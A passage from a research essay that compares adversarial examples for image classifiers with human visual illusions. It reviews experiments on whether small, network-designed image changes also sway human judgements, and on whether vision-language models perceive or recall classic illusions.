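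Failing to find such a change would prove little. Ordinary image files store each pixel value in steps of 1/255, so a limit of 0.01 lets each value move by at most two steps up or down, giving up to five choices. For a photograph with 150,528 values, this allows roughly 10^105,000 different changes. Without a gradient to guide the search, experimenters would have to rely on people's answers, which vary from moment to moment and depend on what those people saw before.

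The conjecture therefore rests mostly on the argument that people recognise objects largely by shape, and that a tiny change leaves shapes and outlines almost intact. There is good evidence for the first claim. When Geirhos and colleagues combined the outline of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people nearly always answered "cat", while standard networks tended to classify the image by its texture. The second claim is less secure. The outlines on the screen hardly change, but the brain has to extract them, and this process can go wrong. In the Zöllner figure, for example, short strokes make parallel lines look tilted. However, those strokes are plainly visible, and nobody has shown that faint ones could have the same effect.

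Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that an illusion takes skill and effort to invent, whereas many adversarial examples take only a single step along the gradient. That is true, but some of the difference comes from the attacker's access to the gradient, and a known illusion is easy to reproduce. For example, Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, released a program that draws new versions of 25 classical illusions from a few settings. Borji makes a better point when he argues that evolution gave up a negligible amount of accuracy, in a tiny fraction of possible scenes, for great reliability everywhere else. Adversarial examples, by contrast, lie close to the photographs a network is supposed to handle.

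The commenter under *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* who found illusions few, interpretable and easy to catch also objected that each time engineers deal with one class of adversarial input, a slightly harder class turns up. Blurring or resizing a picture stops the average attack but not the worst ones. Illusions look easier to list, but the list contains only those somebody has noticed, so the claim that they are few seems only partly right. The checker shadow fools nearly everyone until they cover the rest of the drawing, and an illusion that nobody thought to check would be missing from the list. The objection that illusions are easy to interpret is stronger. Once people know what the fins or the shadow do, they can predict the error, but nothing comparable explains why one faint pattern should mean "power drill" and another "baseball".

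### Who sets the right answer?

If the correct label of a picture is whatever most people say it is, then by definition most people are never wrong. Individuals can still make mistakes, but an attack on people in general cannot succeed, because any change that altered the majority's answer would also alter the correct label.

That is why Elsayed and colleagues keep the original picture's label. They compare this to deciding whether a number is prime, which people in a hurry are probably bad at and which nobody would settle by their votes. The crocodile conjecture also avoids the problem, since it keeps the label "banana" fixed while the picture changes. People could turn out to be wrong, so the conjecture makes a real prediction.

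We need a standard that doesn't depend on the judgement being tested. Borji wants experts or accurate physical measurements, rather than the average person, to determine the labels. This works for the Müller-Lyer lines, because a ruler shows that the majority is mistaken.

A light meter gives an equally clear reading for the checker shadow, but it is less clear that viewers have made a mistake. *The Checker-shadow “Illusion”?* (Ben-Yami, 2018) distinguishes the objects in a picture from the patches of ink that depict them. The top of the cylinder is a circle, although its patch on the page is an ellipse, and we don't call people deluded for seeing a circle. In the same way, square A really is darker than square B in the scene, although their patches match. Viewers judge the squares correctly but wrongly think the patches differ too. Adelson similarly concludes that the effect shows the success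 of a visual system whose job is to identify surfaces, not to measure light. The meter reading can show whether viewers are wrong only after we decide whether the question is about the squares or the patches.

Another standard for error is what people would say if they had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues used this standard when they flashed pictures for less than a tenth of a second. It allows most viewers to be wrong at a glance about something they would get right with more time. It doesn't help with the Müller-Lyer lines, which look unequal however long one stares. With solid objects, people can check what they see by moving themselves or the objects. Anyone can walk up to the hollow mask, and on a real chequered floor one could move the cylinder and watch the shadow leave square B.

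A ruler can't settle whether a photograph shows bananas, but what the camera was pointing at can. If it was pointing at bananas and a change of 0.01 per pixel value made everyone answer "crocodile", everyone would be wrong. The network is wrong for the same reason, whatever people answer. This standard doesn't work for pictures that never came from a camera, or for changes so large that the photograph no longer records the scene. For tiny changes, it is good enough to make the conjecture testable.

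By these standards, most people do misjudge lengths, shades and hollow masks. This leaves only the narrower claim that tiny changes do not make people mistake one kind of object for another.

### Do AI models see the illusions?

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so researchers can test them on illusions by asking what a picture shows. But the models were also trained on text about famous illusions, so their answers may reflect that text rather than the picture. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, showed models pictures that resemble illusions but contain none, such as circles that look different in size and really are different, and many models still reported an illusion.

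*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions, giving credit only if a model correctly answered both a question ("Are the two the same?") and its opposite. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original figures, but only 4.45% when the researchers altered them so that the correct answer was reversed. To check whether the model could see the alteration, they also tested it on figures without the parts that cause the illusion, such as the fins. On these, the alteration lowered its score from 96.55% to 52.24%. The drop was 1.97 times as large with the illusion present (87.27 points against 44.31). GPT-5 often missed the alteration even in the plain figures, but the larger drop with the familiar ones is what one would expect if it was repeating a remembered answer.

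Other models failed differently. For Claude Opus 4.1 the two drops were about equal, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals. When GPT-5 was told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its score rose by 64 points on altered size illusions and fell by 84 on the originals. Sun and colleagues think the gain shows that the model can see the difference when it doesn't rely on memory. But a model that had only switched its usual answer from "the same" to "different" would produce much the same pattern.

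Watanabe's experiment of October 2026 tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on newly drawn figures. It asked separately which line is actually longer and which line looks longer, two questions that earlier tests had tended to conflate. On the first question, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku 3% or 13%, depending on whether it could reason before answering. On the second, the models gave the illusory answer 71 to 89% of the time, even when the prompt had just stated the truth.

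That last prompt ("Even so, which line looks longer?") encourages the model to name a line, so Watanabe also drew each figure in reverse, with the illusion favouring the other side. Among the answers that named a side, Watanabe counted how many named the illusory one. A model that always answered "top" would score 50%. Sonnet, when it could reason first, averaged 85% and scored 100% for both the Müller-Lyer lines and the checker shadow. Haiku without reasoning scored near 50%. So for some models and some figures, the answers depend on the features that produce the illusion, such as the fins and the shadow.

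Recall still explains part of the result. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which destroys the effect for people, the models still reported a triangle 90 to 100% of the time. The near-perfect answers about physical fact are also weaker evidence of sight than they seem, because the two lines in the illusions were always equal, and a model could answer correctly from having read about the Müller-Lyer illusion. The models nearly always detected real differences of 10%, except for Haiku without reasoning, which detected them 77% of the time, but Watanabe included those differences only in figures without the misleading parts. Watanabe did not repeat the test that GPT-5 had failed, in which the lines had fins and really did differ in length.

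Watanabe notes that even where the models' answers follow the picture, they may have learned how people describe such figures without having anything like the human impression. The study included no human viewers and only two models, both from one company. The plain classifiers in the survey by Yang and colleagues may be better evidence of shared assumptions because they were not trained on descriptions of how the figures look, although their illusions are less consistent.

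A model could see the Müller-Lyer lines exactly as people do and still mistake a faintly altered banana for a crocodile, so a shared illusion would not account for adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues treat sensitivity to tiny pixel changes as an illusion that only AI has, and neither Sun and colleagues nor Watanabe tested their models with such changes.

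## Do images built to fool networks also sway people?

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement, so researchers who want to fool people design images to fool networks and hope the images transfer, meaning that they also work on people. This is called a surrogate attack, because the network stands in for a target the attacker cannot inspect. Elsayed and colleagues tried one on people in 2018.

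### A cat altered towards "dog"

The researchers attacked ten standard networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. They also added a layer that blurs a picture away from its centre, much as the eye does, so that the attack would not depend on detail people can't see. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, eight times the common limit for photographs, and people could see the changes on the screen. The main test used only pictures that fooled all ten networks.

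Thirty-eight people had to decide whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a burst of random high-contrast patterns cut off further viewing. At that speed people make mistakes even about unaltered pictures. The researchers wanted these mistakes because a weak influence is hard to detect when nearly all answers are right.

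Any strong pattern laid over a photograph makes it harder to read, so a rise in errors would prove little by itself. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each pattern upside down before adding it. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture, and on two networks not used in the attack it succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up than when it was flipped. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment again, alongside new ones, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and gave the difference as between 4 and 9 percentage points.

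The same pictures reduced accuracy far more in networks that were not used to create them than in people. One of these, a standard network, classified 93% of the cats and dogs correctly when the pattern was flipped and 9% when it was the right way up. For broccoli and cabbage, the figures were 85% and 13%. The attack did transfer to people, but its effect on them was perhaps a tenth of its effect on another network, even with a viewing time short enough to favour the attack.

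The pattern might have hidden the parts of the picture that tell a cat from a dog, while the flipped pattern hid less useful parts. Veerabadran and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Another 50 people, given unlimited time to look at the cats and dogs, still got 13.5% wrong with the attack and 8.9% wrong with the control.

Elsayed and colleagues had a partial answer from including pictures for which both choices were wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a limit of 40/255 on the change, and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. Hiding parts of an aeroplane shouldn't favour either choice. Yet in all three pairs of classes, people chose the one the attack targeted more than half the time. The effect was reliable only when they answered quickly.

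Some of the classes also look alike, which matters. A cat has fur, four legs and a tail, so pushing it towards "dog" is much easier than turning bananas into a crocodile. The results do not settle how much this helped. Spiders and snakes, arguably the least similar pair, gave the weakest evidence of an effect when the right answer was available, though fewer people saw that pair. They showed the strongest effect when both answers were wrong.

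### Two copies of one omelette

The experiments Veerabadran and colleagues added in 2023 avoid several of these problems. They limited the change to each pixel value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255, and people could look for as long as they wanted. Each person saw two differently altered copies of one photograph and had to say which looked more like, for instance, a cat. If the photograph shows an omelette, its real content can't settle the answer, so a faint influence from the alterations may be detectable. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

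The researchers ran three versions online, each with about 390 people. The attacks used six networks, and the classes included birds and bottles as well as cats and dogs.

| The two copies | Question | Choices matching the attack, above 50% | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points | The attack may only sharpen one copy or blur the other |
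| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that pattern mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points | The unmirrored pattern distorts the picture more visibly |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? Or, in other rounds, which is more truck-like? | 5 to 7 points | The question makes little sense |

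The design in the last row is the most convincing. Suppose people merely liked the sharper copy and picked it with probability q whatever the question. If that copy was the one altered towards "cat", their choices would match the attack with probability q when asked about cats and 1 − q when asked about trucks, which averages 50%. They can only do better than 50% if their choices depend on the question. This design also addresses the objection about similar classes, since the pairs included sheep with chair and elephant with clock.

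The bias grew with the perturbation budget. At 2/255, people's choices in this version matched the attack on 52% of trials, while the choices of a network not used to build the attack matched it on 85.3%. People would match the attack 52% of the time if the pattern determined 4% of their choices and the rest were coin tosses. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network.

Inattentive people also effectively guess at random, but that explains little of the gap. To bring 85.3% down to 52%, people would have to ignore the pictures on about 94% of trials, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the eight easy questions included to check attention.

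The two-point bias is very probably real, at least for these pictures and this way of asking. Each person answered 96 ordinary questions. If a quarter of those used the smallest budget, 389 people gave about 9,300 such answers, and chance alone would typically move the average by about half a point, roughly a quarter of the observed bias. The researchers also found no sign that a few unusual pictures were responsible.

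However, when the researchers showed people single altered pictures and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors, even at a budget of 16/255. The smallest budget falls within the limit that Wichmann and Geirhos set for their crocodile conjecture. But the conjecture is not refuted, because finding one omelette very slightly more cat-like than another is not the same as mistaking an omelette for a cat.

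### What people and networks may both be picking up

Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. Average brightness is a simple statistic because it depends only on the pixels' individual values. Higher-order statistics describe which combinations of many pixels tend to occur, such as those along the edge of an ear or in a patch of fur. A pattern that makes a network classify an omelette as a cat might add traces of such combinations that are too weak for people to recognize as fur.

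The main evidence on whether attacks sway people because networks are built like the brain comes from comparing two network designs. Convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, are partly inspired by the primate visual system. Self-attention networks come from language processing and can relate any part of a picture to any other. If the brain-like design mattered, images built to fool convolutional networks should sway people more. People's choices matched the attack 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, a difference too small to be reliable.

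When people chose directly between a copy altered using a convolutional network and one altered using a self-attention network, both towards the same class at 16/255, they clearly favoured the self-attention copy. Those copies had more changes along edges, and the self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape than the convolutional ones did. People's preferences also correlated with the strength of these edges, but only weakly (0.16).

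This makes brain-like design a less likely explanation, and a natural alternative is statistics that anything could learn from photographs. But the researchers reached that alternative largely by elimination. They did not create image changes that altered only particular higher-order statistics, so the evidence shows only that this explanation is probable.

The explanation would fit the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that the faint patterns carry real information about what a photograph shows. If Veerabadran and colleagues are right, people use a little of this information too, but it has almost no effect on their judgment when they can see the omelette.

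### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given surprising answers about some pictures, and asked them to guess its answers. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which an earlier team had evolved on a computer until a network confidently named an object in them. One is a golden blob that the network labelled "bagel".

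When people chose between the machine's label and a random label from another picture, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, they picked the machine's about 10% of the time, compared with 2% expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone reported the second result as the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was 88%.

Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers showed how both figures can be true in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). Luck alone gives an average of one match in 48, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. By that method, a group of blindfolded people would show 45% agreement. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the pictures. The average agreement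 in all eight of the experiments was as follows:

| Pictures | Number of options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, against a random label | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, against the machine's second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guessing the machine's label | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, answering "What is this?" | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
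| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered patch in one corner | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 60% | 50% |

Firestone reviewed *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* before publication and objected that it misrepresented the claim he and Zhou had made. They had only wanted to show that the creators of the fooling images were wrong to call them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Firestone argued that if someone calls a diet totally ineffective, it is a good answer to say that 95% of dieters lost some weight, however little each lost. His argument is fair, and every row of the table supports the modest claim. But the human-error reply depends on how far people and networks agree, and the averages are more informative about that.

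*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) counts only people whose individual answers could be distinguished from guessing. In the first experiment with 48 labels, 47% of participants met that standard. This is a harsh test, because a few dozen answers can be too few to show that someone is slightly better than chance. The paper's criticisms of particular sets of pictures are stronger. With the digits, people mostly answered "8", whichever digit the machine had reported. Some of the altered patches contained what look like miniature pictures of the machine's answer, such as a small fish or a milk jug, which makes the 73% figure less surprising.

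Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers then ran their own experiments, which showed how much the results depend on which labels the experimenter offers. People chose from four labels for each of ten fooling images. When the alternatives to the network's label were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the alternatives also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%. For a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

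Changing the images had a similar effect. Each category had several fooling images, all of which the network classified with equal confidence. When the researchers used the ones that people found least like the category, people's agreement with the network dropped below chance. The researchers also generated new static-like images, and people matched none of them to the network's label more often than chance.

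It is partly fair to object that the researchers chose the suitable alternatives because they fit the pictures, which made a drop inevitable. But random alternatives are no more neutral, since most are easy to rule out. The networks also assigned "volcano" over 99% confidence with all 1,000 of their labels available, including "lighter" and "missile", whereas the picture suggested several candidates to people.

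Zhou and Firestone suggested that if an attack produces visible patterns and transfers between systems, people will tend to find the resulting pictures similar to the target. Dujmović and colleagues also tested 20 such pictures, on each of which at least nine of ten networks agreed. People again did well at picking the target label when the alternatives were random, but did slightly worse than chance when the alternatives also suited the picture. The suggestion may still be right if it means only that the pictures have something in common with the target, but that does not imply people would choose the target over other plausible labels.

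### Anticipating an error and sharing it

A teacher who knows that a pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger can predict that the pupil will work out 52 − 38 as 26. The teacher doesn't make this mistake, and predicting it doesn't suggest a poor grasp of subtraction. Similarly, someone who supposes that machines classify images by colour and texture can guess that a machine will label a golden blob "bagel" without being tempted to call it a bagel themselves. The digit experiment could measure only this kind of guessing, because people were not allowed to give the digit they actually saw.

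Zhou and Firestone asked one group "What is this?" without mentioning the machine's answers, and agreement with the machine was almost the same. This suggests that people were not relying on theories about machines. It doesn't show that they shared the machine's error, because they had to choose one of the 48 labels. "Nothing in particular" was not an option, so choosing "bagel" meant only that this label fitted the image better than the other 47.

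Zhou and Firestone draw this distinction themselves, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. They add, in defence of networks, that a classifier cannot express the difference because it too must pick from a fixed list. This explains why a network names some object when it gets a golden blob, but not why it is so confident.

They answer that the last step of a classifier exaggerates small leads, and that people might look just as confident if their votes were processed the same way. This could work for the static-like images in their study, where people usually chose the machine's label most often. It fails for most of the fooling images, because when people had 48 labels to choose from, the machine's label ranked ninth or tenth in popularity on average. Exaggerating the leads would usually make people look confident in a different label.

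The omelette experiments also measure resemblance, since participants choose the more cat-like of two copies, neither of which shows a cat. Among these studies, the clearest case of people sharing a network's error is the main 2018 test, in which people who could have answered "cat" answered "dog". That result required a glimpse of less than a tenth of a second, a visible pattern and only two possible answers.

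### How far a small bias supports the reply

Most of the evidence that slight changes to images sway people comes from one group of researchers, largely at Google. The first experiment in the 2023 paper is the 2018 experiment, so it isn't a replication, and no independent team seems to have repeated the later experiments by the end of 2026. The nearest recent work is by Reznik and colleagues, who used adversarially trained networks and newly generated pictures. They point out that an attack can transfer because two systems partly correspond, so transfer doesn't show that their category boundaries align.

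With that caution, the results give some support to the claim that people and networks are fragile in the same way. Although the changes were not designed around human judgements, they moved people's choices in the intended direction, even between an elephant and a clock. That would be surprising if a network's "clock" had nothing in common with ours. The bias is evidence against the "all" end of the earlier scale, where a network's concept depends entirely on patterns that people don't use.

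It also fits poorly with "none". Suppose two jurors both notice that a defendant is well dressed, which makes one very slightly more inclined to acquit, while the other acquits on that ground alone. They are sensitive to the same thing, but we would not say that they judge guilt by the same standard. People and standard networks differ similarly in how much the faint patterns influence them. At the smallest budget, the patterns barely affect people's choice between two copies of an omelette, while a network stops recognising the omelette.

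The 2018 and 2023 attacks both affected networks much more than people, so they don't support the claim that networks are no more fragile than people.

These comparisons may make people look more resistant to these attacks than they are. The network that scored 85.3% was not used to build the attack either, but it resembled the six surrogates much more than a brain does. Elsayed and colleagues allowed that people with time to look might be highly vulnerable to attacks that ordinary networks are poorly suited to finding. Better surrogates might therefore produce attacks that affect people more, and attacks built on adversarially trained networks have already changed people's answers.

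## Can small image changes be found that fool people?

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, used adversarially trained networks to find small image changes that strongly affected cells in a monkey's visual cortex. This was one reason to use such networks to design attacks on people. If the networks resemble primate vision closely enough, changes that fool them might also fool people.

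Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether small image changes can fool people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. In the title, "robustified" means adversarially trained, and ANN stands for artificial neural network. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. With each version, they generated changes to photographs from nine classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The untargeted attack pushed a photograph away from its own class, while the targeted attack pushed it towards each of the other eight in turn.

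The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen. People then chose from nine buttons, one for each class, with no time limit. Unlike in the 2018 experiment, no burst of random patterns cut off the view. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used mistakes on those trials to measure how often a person answered carelessly, and corrected the results for it.

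### What the changes did

In the untargeted attack, using the network trained at a budget of 3 and a change of L2 length 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. In the targeted attack with the same network and length, people chose the attacker's target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Changes of the same length made using the standard network only slightly increased people's errors in the untargeted attack and had no effect in the targeted one.

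The 60% figure is more informative. Someone who couldn't make out the picture and guessed among nine buttons would also miss the original class eight times in nine, or 89% of the time. The first result alone could therefore come from an attack that only ruined the photograph. But people guessing at ruined photographs would have picked the attacker's target only about 11% of the time.

The effect did not depend much on the starting picture, at 51% for photographs of the same animals from another source and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. Starting from random static gave 70%, although the results for some targets were often unconvincing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the untargeted attack. Blending in a random photograph of the target animal had no effect at these lengths. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart,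 so a blend of length 30 is still about 77% the original.

Adversarial training can also be too weak or too strong for finding image changes that fool people. The network trained at a budget of 1 worked poorly. Changes made with the network trained at 10 reliably moved people towards the target class, but they were less effective at moving people away from the original class than changes made with the network trained at 3.

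To make the comparison fair, Gaziv and colleagues tested people against a second network, having used neither to build the attack. This network had the same design and training as the one they did use, but different random starting weights. Images had to be changed about twice as much to cause the same rise in errors in people as in the second network. Because the two networks are so similar, attacks should transfer between them more easily than to a brain, so the factor of two may overstate people's resistance.

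These are averages over pictures and people, and some pictures had only two viewers. An average of 60% could mean that each picture sways about 60% of viewers, or that some sway nearly everyone and others hardly anyone. The researchers interpret the result as a sign that a photograph usually lies near several other classes, but not always near all of them.

### How small is a change of length 30?

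*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* sets a limit of 0.01 per pixel value for the crocodile conjecture, which holds that no such change will make people take bananas for a crocodile. A photograph of the usual size has 150,528 pixel values. If every one of them changes by 0.01, the L2 length is

0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.01 × 388 ≈ 3.9

Conversely, a change of length 30 spread evenly over the picture alters each value by 30 / 388, or about 0.077, which is nearly eight times the conjecture's limit.

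An L2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change in one part of the image. With a budget of 30, an attacker can leave nine-tenths of the image alone and change every value in the remaining tenth by about 0.24, a quarter of the full range, which is enough to draw something in a patch 71 pixels wide. A limit on how much each pixel value can change rules this out. An L2 budget of 3.9 therefore includes every change that the conjecture allows and many that it forbids.

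The same conversion puts the earlier experiments on one scale. The lengths below are the maximum each limit allows on a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

| Attack | L2 length | Average change per value | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omelette experiment, smallest limit (2/255) | 3.0 | 0.008 | Matched the attack on 52% of choices between two copies |
| Limit in the crocodile conjecture (0.01) | 3.9 | 0.010 | Not tested on bananas and crocodiles |
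| Omelette experiment, largest limit (16/255) | 24 | 0.063 | Made relatively few errors in naming single pictures |
| Gaziv and colleagues, targeted attack | 30 | 0.077 | Chose the target about 60% of the time |
| 2018 experiment (32/255) | 49 | 0.125 | Made 4 to 9 points more mistakes after a brief glimpse |

The choice of guide seems to matter more than the size of the change. The 2018 attack could use a longer change, and people had less than half as long to look, yet it influenced them much less. Before this experiment, vision researchers commonly assumed that people would recognise an object after any change up to a length of about 30. That assumption was based on random changes, which are poor evidence of what the worst change would do, both for people and for the network in the panda example.

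Apart from its size, the attack came close to what the crocodile conjecture says is impossible. It worked on arbitrary photographs, the attacker chose which wrong answer to induce, and people saw the picture at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds. But the conjecture depends on the size of the change, and nobody seems to have run this kind of attack on people with a limit of 0.01 per value. The researchers tried limits on each pixel value only informally, and judged by eye that the results were comparable. They also estimate that their best guide needed changes with a length of about 9 before people chose the target more than 10% of the time. Their method would therefore probably fail at 3.9, but a better guide might succeed.

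### What people can see

People notice changes much shorter than length 30, because a change can be visible without preventing recognition. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. When the pictures differed by a change of length 1, designed to disturb cells in a monkey's brain, people were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They got 97.4% right when the pictures were obviously different, so they were paying attention. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports pilot data in which people could not detect noise of length 5.

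The limit in the crocodile conjecture is therefore in a range where people often cannot tell an altered picture from the original. This makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it, because neither test tried every possible change. If a change made a viewer see bananas as a crocodile, the viewer would easily detect it, whatever its length.

People call the change to the panda invisible because they cannot see it, but it has a large effect inside the network. In a standard network, Guo and colleagues found that attacks changed the activity of individual units by more than ten times their usual variation across photographs. A change that a person cannot see in a side-by-side comparison cannot also decide what that person sees, so nobody could fail a test that requires an "invisible" change to fool its own viewer. The size of the change in pixels is a crude measure of how much a picture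 has changed, but it is at least the same for people and networks.

### Fooled, or right about a different picture?

The L2 length of a change is a crude measure of how different an image looks to people. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a change of L2 length 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, using a length of 22. Random noise of the same length left the bird and the crab perfectly recognisable. Someone who answers "pineapple" for the first edited picture has not been fooled, because the picture now shows a pineapple.

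Guo and colleagues use this example to argue that changing people's answers with an image change of length above 20 is trivially easy and needs no model of vision. Their argument is a serious objection to treating the 60% figure as proof of a flaw in human vision, but it goes a little too far, because two edited photographs do not show that an editor could do the same to any photograph with any target. The blending test doesn't settle the matter either, since blending spreads a faint dog over the whole picture, whereas an editor would paste a small one where it fits. A skilled human editor working under the same limit on length would have been a better comparison.

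A viewer who answers "cat" to an altered photograph of a dog is wrong about what was photographed, but may be right about the picture if it now shows a cat. Similarly, retouching a portrait to add a moustache deceives people about the sitter without exploiting any weakness in their eyesight.

Several details suggest that many of these viewers were right about the picture. If they had misjudged it in haste, more time should have helped, but they did no better with 800 milliseconds than with 100. The researchers also aimed some attacks at two classes at once, such as frog and bird, and the network often produced a single image in which people could recognise features of both. These attacks seem to work more by adding recognisable features than by disrupting perception. Similarly, in the earlier digit example, the attacker had to erase part of a 9 to make it a 4.

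However, people had to pick the one class that best described the picture, so someone who saw a dog with an oddly catlike face could not say so. People might answer "cat" whether the picture shows a cat, a mixture of cat and dog, or something a careful viewer would still call a dog. Asking them to describe the pictures in their own words would help distinguish these cases.

No limit on pixel distance can separate real changes from tricks in every case. Tramèr and colleagues prove a version of this. If a distance measure always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as solving classification.

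A network can also be too stable. One network for reading handwritten digits had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, changing each pixel's value by up to 0.4 would not alter its correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The network was wrong when it kept its original answer after the digit had changed. It agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by a program and only 12% of those the researchers altered by hand.

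### Attacked pictures in a benchmark

The same problem affects the standard tests of robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues, who estimated that people get about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right, examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. That is three times the conjecture's limit, but less than half the average change in the experiment with nine animals. Three human raters named the original class for about 64% of these pictures, and did markedly better on the unaltered versions.

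The researchers called 727 of the pictures invalid. For each of these, at most one of four raters (the three people and the AI model GPT-4) gave the original label, and no person gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280 of the 10,000 pictures in the test, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a small change can remove much of what identifies an animal. Still, the agreement between people and the network on wrong answers is interesting because the attack was untargeted. When both labeled a picture of a horse "deer", nobody had chosen that label beforehand.

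Bartoldson and colleagues present some of these pictures as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception", but elsewhere they argue that the pictures no longer fit their labels and that a fair benchmark should leave them out. If the pictures do show brittleness, people share the network's error, but if the labels no longer fit, neither is wrong and the network loses points for giving the same answer as people.

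Whether people were fooled or the picture really changed matters for the human-error reply, which needs people to be wrong. It matters much less for deciding whether a network's concept is imperfect or alien. A network that answers "deer" when most people answer "deer" is behaving as if it had the human concept, whether or not the answer is correct. The experiments with adversarially trained networks therefore count against an alien concept even if no viewer was fooled. At a length of 30, "the picture really changed" seems the better description of many cases, though probably not all.

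### Single sites in a monkey's brain

Researchers can avoid having to decide which answer is right by recording from neurons instead of asking for judgments. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Each site picks up several neighbouring neurons, and how strongly they fire together depends on what kind of object the monkey sees.

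The researchers couldn't compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they trained a neural network to predict how its cells would respond. They started with an adversarially trained network and used it to design image changes predicted to alter a site's firing. They showed the monkey the altered and unaltered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, counted the spikes, and retrained the network overnight to match the cells' responses. They repeated this over six days. For changes of length 1, the effect on the cells grew 2.7 times between the second day and the sixth, so the network was getting better at designing them.

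To compare cells with the units in a network, they used

sensitivity = largest change in response found within the budget / usual spread of responses across photographs

On this measure, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The researchers had full access to the networks' gradients but had to attack the sites through an imperfect model, so the sites' true sensitivity could only be higher than measured.

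The attacks could also make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred class as strongly as to one from its most preferred class. This took a change of length 4 on average, and 2.5 at one site described in detail. With changes of length 10, sites fired at about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the natural pictures they responded to most. The altered pictures usually did not look like the most preferred class.

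An image change of length 4 is almost exactly at the limit in the crocodile conjecture, yet nobody has shown that changes of that size alter people's answers much. Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and suggest that perception might be less stable than assumed, or that the brain might correct the errors of single sites when it combines them. The later experiment with people gives some support to the first explanation, but much larger image changes were still needed to alter people's answers than to alter the responses of single sites.

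Simple geometry shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose the changes that move different sites point in unrelated directions, so that none helps or hinders another. The size of the change needed to move several sites together then grows with the square root of their number. If moving one site takes a change of length 4, a change of length 30 can move (30 / 4)², or about 56 sites. A person's answer presumably depends on far more than one cell, so changing the answer takes a larger change to the image than changing one cell's response. The figure of 56 is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real cells share many of their inputs.

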